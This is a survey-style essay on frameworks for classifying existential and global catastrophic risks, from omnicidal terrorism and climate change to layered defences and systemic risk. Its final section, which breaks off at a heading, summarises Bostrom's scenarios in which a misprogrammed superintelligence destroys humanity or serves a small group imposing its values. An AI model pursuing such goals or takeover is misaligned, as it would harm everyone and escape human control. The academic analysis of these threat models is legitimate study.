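Kallenborn and Ackerman think that among 8 billion people at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. They find some comfort in the fact that a lone person would currently have much more difficulty doing so than a group. A group usually needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies support killing everyone. They suggest three:

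- a belief that the corrupt world must end so that a better one can replace it
- a form of environmentalism that values the rest of nature above human survival
- a strong version of negative utilitarianism, the view that the aim of morality is to reduce suffering, which could make ending all life seem kind

They have found no violent group that has adopted negative utilitarianism as its cause. Overall, they judge that terrorists' ambitions have far exceeded their abilities, and they call the chance of an existential catastrophe through terrorism "extremely low", at least for now and some time to come.

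Torres is more worried about the future. Climate change and the loss of species could increase conflict and anger, rapid technological change could encourage apocalyptic movements, and a larger population will contain more fanatics if their share stays the same. As support, Torres cites a 2010 poll in which 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. This is poor evidence of danger, because most people who expect the end of the world are willing to wait for it. Kallenborn and Ackerman are concerned only with the minority who believe that they must bring it about themselves.

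### Motives, aims and responsibility

Two people with the same motive may want very different things, so Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, added a classification by aim, which is largely independent of motive. It has four categories of aim. A group can have more than one, although many have only one as their final goal. The examples in the table come from Torres's earlier paper and from Kallenborn and Ackerman.

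| Aim | Example | Motive | Existential if it succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a large part of humanity | RISE, a group that hoped to repopulate the Earth with a chosen few | Environmental | Only if the survivors never recovered |
| Destroy civilisation | Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" | Opposition to industrial technology | Only if nobody could rebuild it |
| Start worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war | Aum Shinrikyo | Religious | Only if the damage was permanent |
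| Cause human extinction | The Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto calls for humanity's removal | Environmental | Yes |

RISE and the Gaia Liberation Front would both count as environmental extremists in a classification by motive, but only the Gaia Liberation Front wanted humans to go extinct. The difference affects what police should look for because, as Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, a group that plans to repopulate the Earth has no use for a weapon that would make the planet uninhabitable.

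Classifying agents by aim still focuses on people who want a disaster. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, is more concerned with the organisations that create the danger, which he calls "Agents of Doom". In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil-fuel industry among them. The Cambridge research centre CSER quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from the same source, "secretive, unchecked, power".

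Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, argues that a few powerful producers are responsible for every catastrophic hazard that humans create, and that they have done much to block attempts to deal with these hazards. These organisations want profit, influence or military security, and the danger is a side effect, so neither of Torres's classifications would include them as deliberate agents. Kemp sees the small number of producers as a reason for hope, because governments can more easily restrain a few organisations than change everyone's behaviour, and restraining them could reduce several risks together.

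The argument works best for hazards that need large organisations, such as nuclear arsenals. It would work less well if hundreds of thousands of hobbyists could alter viruses at home. The companies that sold the equipment would bear some responsibility, but curbing their power would not remove the equipment people already owned. Kemp's approach is therefore most useful while dangerous tools are expensive and few, and Torres's becomes more useful as they get cheaper. Torres now recommends combining the two, since someone has to create a dangerous technology before anyone else can misuse it.

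### The seven origin classes

In 2020, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg proposed a broader classification in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that includes natural hazards, accidents, terrorism, pollution and war. They wanted to know how each risk gets past society's attempts to prevent it. The paper also classifies risks by how the damage grows and how it reaches everyone, but its classes of origin depend on only two variables.

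The two variables are the number of people whose actions would produce the risk (none, few or many) and what those people know and intend. They may not foresee the harm, they may foresee it without wanting it, or they may intend it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge and intention are, strictly speaking, separate, but put both on one scale because people can hardly intend a harm without knowing that it is possible.

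| Class | People involved | The harm is | Example | Suggested prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | None | Outside human control | An asteroid strike | Research to find hazards, understand them and make them rarer |
| Unseen | Few | Unforeseen | An unprecedented technology with an unknown danger | Careful risk management, regular searches for new risks, and ways for warnings to reach decision-makers |
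| Accident | Few | Foreseen but unintended | An engineered pathogen escaping from a laboratory | Safety rules, fail-safe designs, compulsory insurance, or giving up the technology |
| Malicious | Few | Intended | Terrorists releasing an engineered virus | Combating extremism and restricting dangerous information |
| Latent | Many | Unforeseen | Asbestos, on a much smaller scale | The same measures as for unseen risks |
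| Commons | Many | Foreseen but unintended | Failure to limit global warming | National and international cooperation, and a political voice for future generations |
| Conflict | Many | Intended | War or genocide | National and international cooperation |

The boundary between few and many lies at roughly 100,000 to a million people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say it is not sharp, and that risks close to it will have features of both groups. They still think it is useful because most plausible risks involve either far fewer people, such as a company or military unit, or far more, such as the population of a major power.

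Some of the suggested remedies have limits. Insurance makes the owners of a dangerous laboratory pay in advance for the accidents they are likely to cause, but no insurer could pay out after human extinction. Insurance could help only by discouraging the carelessness that also causes smaller accidents. The prospect of being blamed for a disaster makes people more careful, but it also gives them more reason to hide their mistakes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that accountability has to be enforceable in practice.

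The "malicious" class is wider than Torres's idea of deliberate existential terror. It requires only that a small group intends widespread harm, whether or not it intends extinction. If extremists tried to kill a million people with a virus and the virus killed everyone, Torres would call the extinction an error, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call the risk malicious. Their definition is better for prevention, because the police would need to stop the group in either case, though Torres's is better for estimating how many people want humanity to end.

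The essay *On extinction risk, commons risk, and “natural” disasters* singles out the commons class as especially useful. This class covers dangers that people know about but keep adding to, because each person gains from an activity while others bear most of the harm. Most sustainability problems are of this kind.

But this kind of problem doesn't require many people. Suppose that a dozen laboratories study a dangerous virus, and each skips precautions because it fears a rival will publish first. Under the table's categories, the result would be an accident, since only a few thousand people take part. Safety rules would help, but a laboratory that followed strict ones would fall behind unless its rivals followed them too. The remedy is an agreement between the laboratories, which the table lists only for larger groups.

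It can also be unclear whom to count. If a dictator orders a nuclear attack, a small chain of command may be enough to carry it out, which suggests classifying the risk as malicious. But combating extremism would do little to stop a head of state. Counting the army and the population behind the dictator makes the risk a conflict, for which the table recommends diplomacy. Counting everyone who makes the attack possible is more useful here, but applying the same rule to terrorists would mean also counting whoever made their equipment.

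### Climate change

Burning fossil fuels was a latent risk for decades because people did not know it could dangerously warm the planet. It became a commons risk as they found out. The physical process stayed the same, so a hazard can change class simply because people learn more about it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think climate change could still be partly latent. If the climate is more sensitive to greenhouse gases than scientists expect, continued emissions might cause a catastrophe that few people foresaw. However, this risk is not simply unforeseen, because scientists already know about it and have published estimates of its probability. Kemp gives an 18 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gas concentrations would cause at least 4.5°C of warming.

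People would be much less able to foresee the effects of such warming on food, migration and war. Kemp notes that fewer than 10 per cent of the mentions of temperature rise in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, refer to 3°C or more. So ordinary warming is a commons risk, while extreme warming lies between a commons risk and a latent one. The two parts need different policies: agreements to cut emissions for the first, and more research into the worst cases for the second.

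The answer also depends on whose knowledge counts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider mainly what the people carrying out the activity know, so a risk can be unforeseen by their definition even if someone else knows about it. Kemp says that several large fossil-fuel companies suppressed their own climate research and that the industry paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the science. If so, the same emissions were a foreseen risk for some executives but still a latent one for many of their customers.

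Kemp mainly objects to the idea that the whole public is to blame. He points out that ten historical emitters produced over 75 per cent of cumulative emissions, and the richest 1 per cent of people produced 15 per cent of emissions between 1990 and 2015. But on these figures climate change still belongs with the risks that many people create, because these groups are large by the standard of the seven classes. One per cent of the world's population in 2015 was about 70 million people, at least seventy times the boundary between few and many, and the other 99 per cent produced most of the emissions.

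Kemp has a stronger case about the political response. A few companies can delay a law even if they could not produce all the emissions themselves. He also rejects the common assumption that a country loses by acting first. Cutting fossil fuel use prevents deaths from air pollution and makes energy supplies more secure, so he argues that it would usually benefit a country whatever its neighbours did. If he is right, the main obstacle is the power of those who would lose money, and international agreements alone would not remove it. The commons label describes who creates the hazard but can mislead people about who is preventing a solution.

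### A laboratory escape

If researchers know that a pathogen is dangerous and it escapes despite their precautions, the risk is a clear example of an accident. It would instead be an unseen risk if the researchers had altered a harmless microbe without realizing it could now cause disease, or a malicious risk if one of them had carried the pathogen out on purpose.

After a real outbreak, investigators might not know which of these had happened. That uncertainty matters less for prevention than for punishment, since secure storage would make both accidents and theft less likely. But secure storage would not help if the researchers did not realize the altered microbe was dangerous and stored it as though it were harmless.

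Home laboratories are harder to classify. The table groups risks by the number of people needed to cause the harm, so this risk counts as an accident, because one person's mistake is enough. But if 930,000 people ran such laboratories and each had a one in a million chance of a disastrous mistake in a year, the yearly risk would be about 60 per cent, even though no individual had been very careless. Inspectors could visit a few dozen professional laboratories, whereas controlling almost a million private ones would be more like enforcing limits on pollution. How hard the harm is to prevent therefore depends on how many people could cause it, which the table does not show.

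### An accidental nuclear war

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss a nuclear power that launches its missiles because a faulty warning system has reported an attack. They class this as an accident, because few people are involved and engineers know that such faults can happen. If a conventional war escalated until one side used nuclear weapons on purpose, they would class it as a conflict.

The word "accident" describes only part of a nuclear war started by a false alarm. The fault in the warning system is unintended, but the commander who responds to it means to destroy another country, mistakenly believing that an attack is under way. Classifying the war by the intention behind the launch would make it a conflict. The accident label is more useful for engineers, who can add a second, independent warning system or give commanders more time to check.

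Measures against conflict would also help. Commanders are probably more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis than in a calm year, so better relations between the two countries would reduce the danger even if the machines were no more reliable. Giving up nuclear weapons would prevent both kinds of war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention abandoning a technology as a general remedy for accidents, and this remedy best fits Kemp's view that responsibility lies with those who build and keep the arsenals.

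### What "non-agential" means

People who describe a risk as "non-agential" may mean that no agent causes it, that nobody intends it, or that no single agent is responsible for it. A risk can be non-agential in one of these senses but not in the others.

| Risk | Does an agent cause it? | Does anyone intend harm? | Could one person or small group cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | No | No | No |
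| Climate change | Yes | No | No |
| Laboratory escape | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear war after a false alarm | Yes | Yes, because of a mistake | Yes, once the weapons exist |
| Terrorist release of a virus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If "non-agential" means that no agent is involved, only the asteroid qualifies. If it means that nobody intends harm, climate change and the laboratory escape qualify as well. If it means that no small group could cause the catastrophe, the asteroid and climate change qualify but the laboratory escape does not.

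Torres's use of "agential risk" has changed. In the 2016 paper, the term included mistakes, such as a laboratory escape. The 2023 paper describes agential risks as those that arise when agents "willing to destroy the world" gain the technology to do it, which leaves mistakes out.

Even the 2016 definition is hard to apply consistently. Torres puts climate change in a separate class of accidental by-products of industrial civilisation, although people choose to run power stations and use them to achieve their ends. The best reason for keeping it separate is that no single power station could cause the catastrophe. But Torres puts disasters caused by physics experiments in the same class, and a small team can operate a particle accelerator. By the paper's definitions, such a disaster would be an agential error. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid the problem by treating physics experiments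 as a possible source of unseen risk, along with other new activities that need only a few people.

When no single agent is responsible for a risk, several can still share responsibility for it. A driver, an oil company and a government that subsidises fuel can each bear part of the responsibility for climate change, and their shares can be very unequal. Kemp's question about who is most responsible therefore makes sense even for a risk that no one could have created alone.

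## How harm spreads and why defences fail

Most harmful events come nowhere near killing everyone, because people tend to avoid doing things that harm them, they work together to contain damage once it starts, and some live far enough away to escape. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe these as three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. They classify extinction risks by how they get past each layer, using seven origin classes for prevention, scaling classes for response and endgame classes for resilience. Every extinction risk therefore belongs to three classes, one of each type.

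### How damage becomes global

The scaling class depends on how much damage has occurred by the time people can first respond, and on how the damage grows after that.

A large risk does enormous damage from the outset, so there is no small early stage to contain. The standard example is an asteroid ten kilometres across. Astronomers might see it years ahead, but deflecting it would count as prevention rather than containment. After the impact, people would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand.

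A leverage risk starts small and grows enormously in one or a few steps. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think such steps are most common in systems designed to concentrate power or control. For example, a few people in a nuclear chain of command could start a war that kills millions. There are few chances to intervene, but blocking a single step may be enough, so it is worth finding those steps in advance and guarding them.

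A cascading risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. A single case then leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and 177,000 in the eleventh, so a delay of one round triples the number of new cases. If precautions halved the rate of infection from the start, the tenth round would contain only about 58 new cases.

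A cascade is harder to stop when it spreads widely before anyone notices, as a virus with a long incubation period can, or when governments distrust each other too much to cooperate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting damage early and keeping plans that are ready for immediate use and that the disaster itself cannot disable. For example, instructions for coping with a power cut should not be stored only on computers.

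War is hard to place in one scaling class. A conventional war can escalate through many separate decisions, which looks like a cascade, and then grow enormously when one side uses nuclear weapons. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class such a war as a leverage risk because of the nuclear step. But diplomats could intervene at any earlier step, so the label leaves out many of the best opportunities to stop the war.

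### How a catastrophe reaches everyone

A global catastrophe causes extinction only if it kills everyone (a direct risk) or leaves the survivors unable to survive in the long term (an indirect risk). These risks fall into five endgame classes.

| Endgame class | How it leads to extinction | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity (direct) | The harm is everywhere people could live | A deadly toxin throughout the atmosphere | Settlements on other planets |
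| Vector (direct) | People carry the harm with them | A pandemic | Isolated communities and self-sufficient refuges |
| Agency (direct) | Someone deliberately tries to reach everybody | An attacker who hunts down survivors | Measures that still work after society has broken down |
| Habitat (indirect) | The environment can no longer support people | Years of failed harvests after an asteroid impact | Self-sufficient refuges and secure food production |
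| Capability (indirect) | Society loses an ability that it needs in the long run | A collapse from which nobody recovers | Knowledge and tools for rebuilding |

Researchers disagree about how much protection new refuges would add. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the philosopher Karim Jebari, who proposed underground refuges that people would occupy continuously, and Nick Beckstead, who argued that extra refuges would make only a limited difference because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer similar protection.

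One of their examples, a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus, shows how a risk can get past all three layers. Its origin class is malicious, and it gets past prevention if nobody stops the group from obtaining and releasing the virus. The virus then spreads from person to person, so its scaling class is cascading. Quarantine or a vaccine could still contain it, unless it had reached most countries before anyone noticed. In the endgame it is a vector risk, because its hosts carry it wherever they go. To kill everyone directly, it would also have to reach people in shelters, on submarines and in remote communities.

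If the virus missed a few of these groups, the endgame class could change. A disease that killed 99.9999 per cent of 8 billion people would leave about 8,000 alive. Humanity would then die out only if the survivors could not recover, which would technically make the risk indirect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that defences against direct risks would still matter, since any disease that killed so many people must have been able to reach almost everyone.

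The endgame classes also separate disasters that look alike. If a false alarm starts a nuclear war and smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight until everyone starves, the war is a leverage risk with a habitat endgame. If some people instead survive the cold but never rebuild, and later die in a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided, it is a leverage risk with a capability endgame. Emergency food could save humanity in the first case, but in the second the survivors would also need to recover lost skills and technology.

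### Multiplying the three chances

To cause extinction, a risk has to get past every layer of defence. Its probability is therefore the product of three others:

P(extinction) = P(start) × P(global, given start) × P(everyone dies, given global)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of starting this century. If it starts, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming global, and if it becomes global, it has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Halving any one of the three probabilities would reduce it to 1 in 20,000.

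Reducing any of the three probabilities lowers the extinction risk by the same proportion. Cutting the chance of a start from 10 to 9.5 per cent would lower the extinction risk to only about 1 in 10,500. Cutting the last probability from 1 to 0.5 per cent, also a fall of half a percentage point, would halve it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three probabilities people could halve the most times with the money available.

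The answer usually changes as they spend, because the cheapest improvements to a layer come first. Suppose the first $1 million spent on any layer halves its probability of failure, and each further $1 million reduces the remaining probability by a tenth. Spending $3 million on one layer would reduce the extinction risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 25,000. Spending $1 million on each of the three layers would reduce it to 1 in 80,000.

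Spreading the money across layers of defence isn't always best. A small budget may run out while one layer still offers the cheapest improvements. Some projects, such as a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid, are also useless until they are complete, so funding only part of one gives no protection.

Sometimes one layer of defence can hardly be improved. If a large asteroid hits Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly become global, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues doubt that much could be done at that stage. They would divide funding between prevention, by finding and deflecting asteroids, and resilience, by securing food production.

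The calculation is also less reliable when a change to one layer affects another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions during a pandemic, which could slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment that would stop it from being fatal. Their analysis leaves out such interactions.

Better prevention can also make the remaining catastrophes look worse on average. Suppose half of all laboratory escapes involve mild germs that never spread far, and new safety rules stop only those. The chance of an escape would halve, but the chance that a given escape became global would double, because only those involving dangerous germs would be left. The extinction risk would stay the same. Anyone using the formula therefore has to check which catastrophes a precaution would prevent, as well as how many.

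The case for spreading the money also assumes that the aim is to prevent extinction. In the example above, the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. Halving the chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone would not change this figure. Someone who mainly wanted to prevent billions of deaths would therefore spend more on prevention and response.

### Where different hazards do the same damage

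*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; a reprint of their 2018 paper) describes a scenario by the critical systems that fail, the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the reasons people do not prevent or limit it. It starts with the critical systems, which the scaling and endgame classes barely cover.

A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The scheme lists 45 critical systems, from physical conditions and chemical cycles through cells and organs to ecosystems and technology. Higher-level systems depend on lower-level ones, as farming depends on a stable climate. Losing a lower-level system threatens survival more directly, but the present population could not be this large without higher-level systems such as food supply and health care, so their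 failure could also kill enormous numbers of people.

Harm can spread globally in three ways. Some hazards naturally act on a global scale because of their size or because air and water carry them. Others are replicators, which make copies of themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and some ideas. Hazards can also spread through human networks, such as air routes and the internet. These mechanisms can combine. A virus travels faster when infected people fly, and one that infected several species of fish could spread on ocean currents.

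Avin and colleagues apply the scheme to eight scenarios. Their table sets critical systems against spread mechanisms and marks where each scenario would be most likely to do damage. A scenario can appear in many cells. The simpler table below gives one plausible route for each scenario.

| Scenario | What could fail | How the failure could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Sunlight, and then harvests | Dust in the atmosphere |
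| Volcanic super-eruption | Sunlight, and then harvests | Volcanic gases and aerosols in the atmosphere |
| Nuclear war | Sunlight, and then harvests | Soot in the atmosphere |
| Natural pandemic | The human body | Infection, helped by air travel |
| Bioengineered pathogen | The human body | Infection, helped by air travel |
| Ecosystem collapse | Food chains | A disease of fish that ocean currents carry |
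| Weaponised artificial intelligence | Power and health services | Digital networks |
| Sudden end to geoengineering | A stable climate, and then harvests | Rapid warming of the whole planet |

Geoengineering here means cooling the planet artificially, for example by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. If the releases suddenly stopped, the planet would warm very quickly.

The first three scenarios all lead to lost sunlight and failed harvests. Preparing food sources that do not depend on photosynthesis, such as mushrooms grown on dead wood in the dark, would help in all three. Avin and colleagues therefore argue that such preparations may deserve more attention than they seem to when each danger is considered alone. Someone who studied only asteroids, for example, might conclude that an impact was too unlikely to justify them.

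Of the three hazards, the case for alternative foods rests almost entirely on eruptions and nuclear war. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a report for the United Nations and the International Science Council, gives a 1 in 6 chance per century of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more. Even eruptions in this class that are well below the size of a super-eruption could cut the food supply of between 1 billion and 2.9 billion people. The chance of an impact by an asteroid a kilometre or more across is about 1 in 120,000 per century, so an eruption of this class is about 20,000 times as likely. The report also cites an estimate that a nuclear winter could starve up to 5 billion people.

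The same food might also be harder to produce after some disasters than others. An eruption would leave most of the world's factories and ports intact, whereas a nuclear war could destroy many of them. Avin and colleagues accept that a precaution's priority depends on its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk, as well as on how many risks it addresses. Their table shows how many scenarios could cause each kind of failure, but not how likely those scenarios are.

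### The missing third dimension

Avin and colleagues wanted to include a table of the human failures that let a catastrophe happen, but found it difficult to produce. They sort these failures into individual, interpersonal and institutional ones, and those beyond any single institution. For example, individuals may misjudge a risk, and countries may fail to enforce an agreement.

The difficulty is that each scenario would have to be split up. A pandemic classed as natural in their table could begin because a government spent too little on monitoring diseases in animals, or because a laboratory accidentally released a pathogen. The disease would affect the body and spread in the same way in both cases, but the remedies would differ. The laboratory case would have to be split again, depending on whether a technician lacked skill, the laboratory had too few staff, or nobody enforced the safety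 rules. With 45 critical systems, and supposing only ten spread mechanisms and twenty kinds of failure, the full table would have 9,000 cells.

A table that showed only which systems broke down and how the damage spread would leave out much of what an investigator would want to know, including why defences failed. A tsunami set off the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, but Avin and colleagues see a conflict of interest as one reason the safeguards failed. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also had the job of promoting it.

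They suggest that experts in many fields could fill in the larger scheme together and keep it up to date. It would then also serve as an index of whom to consult about a new danger. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg avoid the problem by using fewer, broader classes. Their seven origins, three scaling classes and five endgames give 105 combinations, and nobody has to list individual systems or institutions.

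### Vulnerability and exposure

A list of asteroids, viruses and weapons does not explain why one society would survive a shock that destroyed another. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which also first appeared in 2018, argue that research on existential risk has concentrated too much on hazards. They adapt a formula from disaster research:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

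Exposure here means the point where a hazard meets a vulnerability. In the earthquake example, the vulnerability is buildings that could collapse, and the exposure is their location in an earthquake zone. The multiplication signs express the idea that the risk disappears if the hazard, vulnerability or exposure is missing, though none of the three is a measured quantity.

On this view, a society with severe weaknesses could collapse after a series of small shocks that would barely affect a stronger one. Liu and colleagues call such slow and complicated disasters "boring apocalypses". They point to historical civilisations that declined through many interacting problems. They worry that people could defeat a pandemic or abolish nuclear weapons, believe themselves safe, and then succumb to social conflict or the collapse of ecosystems a few decades later.

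They accept that vulnerability hardly matters for a few extreme hazards. If a physics experiment destroyed the region of space around Earth, stronger institutions would not help. For most other hazards, they classify both vulnerability and exposure by how each arose.

| How it arises | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| From being human and living on Earth | People need regular supplies of food, water and air | Earth has supervolcanoes |
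| Passively or indirectly | Nobody has put an asteroid defence in place | Unsustainable fishing |
| Actively or directly | The world depends on a few staple crops | Deforestation |
| Intentionally | Nuclear forces stand ready to launch when they detect an attack | States keep nuclear weapons to deter each other |

The intentional row covers risks that people accept for the sake of something else. Governments keep missiles ready to launch because they think it deters attack, even though it makes an accidental war more likely. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, although the city remained unsafe. Liu and colleagues accept that residents may have good reasons to stay, and argue that people and societies often make decisions for reasons that have nothing to do with survival.

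These categories are hard to apply consistently. Unsustainable fishing and deforestation both damage ecosystems as a side effect of producing something people want, but Liu and colleagues class fishing as indirect exposure and deforestation as direct. They list a lack of global coordination on existential risks as a passive vulnerability, but elsewhere describe a failure to coordinate on climate change as an active one. They acknowledge that the line between the two is thin.

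Vulnerability and exposure can be just as hard to tell apart. Liu and colleagues suggest that shared systems such as the internet are a form of exposure because they create new places for hazards and weaknesses to meet. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) includes exposure within vulnerability because a system such as the air traffic network, which looks like a vulnerability, can also expose everybody by turning a local epidemic into a global one. The distinction works well for an earthquake, which strikes a particular place, but less well for a disaster that spreads to people who could never have expected it to reach them.

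### Risk from the system as a whole

Systemic risk comes from how the parts of a system interact, so it can be high even if each part seems safe. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all fall at once.

Suppose 100 separate ladders each have a 1 per cent chance of falling in a year. On average one will fall, and it is practically impossible for all of them to fall independently. Now suppose that tying them together reduces the yearly chance of any fall to 1 in 1,000, but that every fall brings down all 100. The average number of ladders that fall drops from one a year to one every ten years, but the yearly chance of losing them all rises from practically zero to 1 in 1,000.

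World trade protects countries from small shocks, because a country with a poor harvest can buy grain from its neighbours. But a country that relies on imports can also suffer when something goes wrong far away. In March 2021 a single ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

Arnscheidt and colleagues use the term "amplification" for the process by which a hazard does far more damage than its direct impact. People can amplify a hazard by trying to protect themselves. When global food prices rise, for example, governments often restrict trade, which usually raises prices further.

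Arnscheidt and colleagues think three trends have made the world more vulnerable to large shocks. People and goods have become more closely connected, and the yearly number of air passengers rose from 2 billion in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. Crops, languages and institutions have become less varied, which leaves fewer alternatives if something fails. People also depend on complicated technology that no individual fully understands. Each trend has benefits, and connections in particular make small shocks easier to absorb, so the net effect, which Arnscheidt and colleagues do not try to calculate, depends on how often large shocks occur.

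Their framework also includes latent risk, a danger that exists now but becomes active only if conditions change. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg had earlier used the term for harm that many people cause without foreseeing it. Suddenly ending geoengineering would cause rapid warming. Scientists already foresee this, so the risk isn't latent in the earlier sense, but it would remain latent in the newer sense for as long as the cooling continued. The loss of older technologies is also latent in the newer sense, because it does little harm today but could prevent survivors from rebuilding after a collapse.

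Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that humanity faces a single global catastrophic "risk" rather than separate "risks". Climate change, nuclear weapons and fragile trade all add to the same total. This view makes it easier to see how dangers combine, but they acknowledge that focusing on the whole system can obscure the human choices that create them, and that some people and organisations contribute far more than others.

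### Can a scheme be too broad to sort anything?

Liu and colleagues' examples of vulnerability include handshakes and similar greetings, social norms that favour large families, and the worldwide taste for the same foods. Almost anything could weaken a society, so if all of these belong in a classification of existential risks, it is hard to say what does not. Liu and colleagues admit that the added complexity makes responses harder to design, and leave open whether the benefits outweigh this difficulty.

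One answer is that these schemes are checklists of things that contribute to risk. A checklist can have overlapping items and still be useful if it reminds people of something they would have missed. An official preparing for a pandemic might think of vaccines but forget that many citizens distrust the government and could refuse them. Seeing cultural vulnerability on the list would prompt the official to check for this.

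This answers the complaint that the categories overlap, but a checklist that includes everything still doesn't show where to start. The three-factor product can help set priorities. A weakness matters if removing it would noticeably reduce the chance that a catastrophe starts, becomes global or kills everyone. Abolishing handshakes might slightly slow an epidemic but would do nothing about most other dangers. Better monitoring of new diseases could help people contain an outbreak before it spread far. These estimates would be rough, but they would separate important weaknesses from trivial ones.

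Stauffer and colleagues tried to narrow the field by asking experts. They began with 302 hazards on a United Nations list and asked which could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. They used 254 responses and picked out the ten hazards on which the experts agreed most strongly:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, and failures of internet-connected devices
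- international armed conflict, and the environmental damage it causes

The respondents also named climate change and artificial intelligence, which were missing from the original list. Stauffer and colleagues treat both as drivers that can create or worsen many other hazards.

The method used to narrow 302 hazards to ten measures agreement, not the size of the danger. All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict thought it could escalate. Flash floods received 38 votes in favour and 39 against, so they did not make the list, even though more people voted for them than for armed conflict. Any hazard with at least five responses could qualify, so a handful of specialists who agreed could outweigh a much larger group that was divided.

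The ten hazards also overlap. Armed conflict can lead to nuclear war, which releases radiation and disrupts infrastructure, so one disaster could involve half the list. Harmful algal blooms can poison seafood and kill fish, but Stauffer and colleagues do not explain how the blooms could kill a tenth of humanity, their threshold for a global catastrophe. A shorter list is easier to use, but experts still need to explain how each hazard could become global.

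### Risk factors

A risk factor is a condition that raises existential risk by weakening defences, without directly causing a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of weak global governance, which could make many different catastrophes more likely and harder to stop.

Weak governance can damage all three layers of defence. Governments that cannot agree on safety rules are less able to prevent a dangerous pathogen from escaping. If it does escape, they may hide the outbreak or compete for medicines instead of cooperating. If the disease then disrupts farming worldwide, they may keep food for their own citizens while people elsewhere starve.

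Because the three probabilities multiply, a moderate change in each can change the total a lot. If weak governance made each one and a half times as high, the chance of extinction in the earlier example would be about 3.4 times as high, rising from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 3,000. Weak governance could also raise the risk from war, climate change and technologies not yet invented. Improving governance might therefore do more good than a precaution against one hazard, though it could also be much harder.

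A global catastrophe can itself be a risk factor, because people may be unable to cope with a second disaster soon after the first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert to Tenerife. The extra planes blocked the usual routes to the runway, so aircraft had to taxi along the runway. The attack contributed indirectly to the collision by removing a safeguard that would normally have kept the planes apart.

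Whether something is a hazard or a risk factor depends on its role in a particular disaster. A regional war is a hazard for the people it kills, and also a risk factor if it stops governments from cooperating against a pandemic. Most vulnerabilities are risk factors, but "risk factor" is the wider term because it also covers events that create new weaknesses.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that global cooperation may also make countries more dependent on each other, which increases systemic risk if they manage that dependence badly. An agreement to report outbreaks promptly would strengthen the response to a pandemic without adding much dependence. An agreement to rely on one country for most of the world's vaccines might make them cheaper, but it would leave everyone short if that country's factories failed. "Weak global governance" is too broad a description to help a government choose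 which agreement to sign, so a useful account of this risk factor has to identify the specific rule or institution that is missing.

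## How artificial intelligence fits the categories

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can contribute to a catastrophe as a tool that people use, as an agent that pursues a goal, or as one part of a social change that nobody planned. The same system can have more than one of these roles, which makes AI risks hard to place in schemes that sort risks by cause.

Bostrom's 2002 paper included two scenarios involving artificial intelligence. In the entry on badly programmed superintelligence, people mistakenly give the machine a goal that leads it to wipe out humanity. For example, if asked to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In another entry, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and imposes the group's values on the world. The machine acts as an agent in both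 cases, but in the second it is also the group's tool.

Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the likely causes of sudden extinction, just ahead of engineered germs. He defined this kind of extinction as the result of "either an accident or a deliberate act of destruction". His example of a machine that takes the solar system apart to build a giant calculator fits both descriptions, because the programmers make a mistake but the machine acts to serve its goal. Choosing between the two labels means deciding whether a machine's goals count as intentions.

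### Tool or agent?

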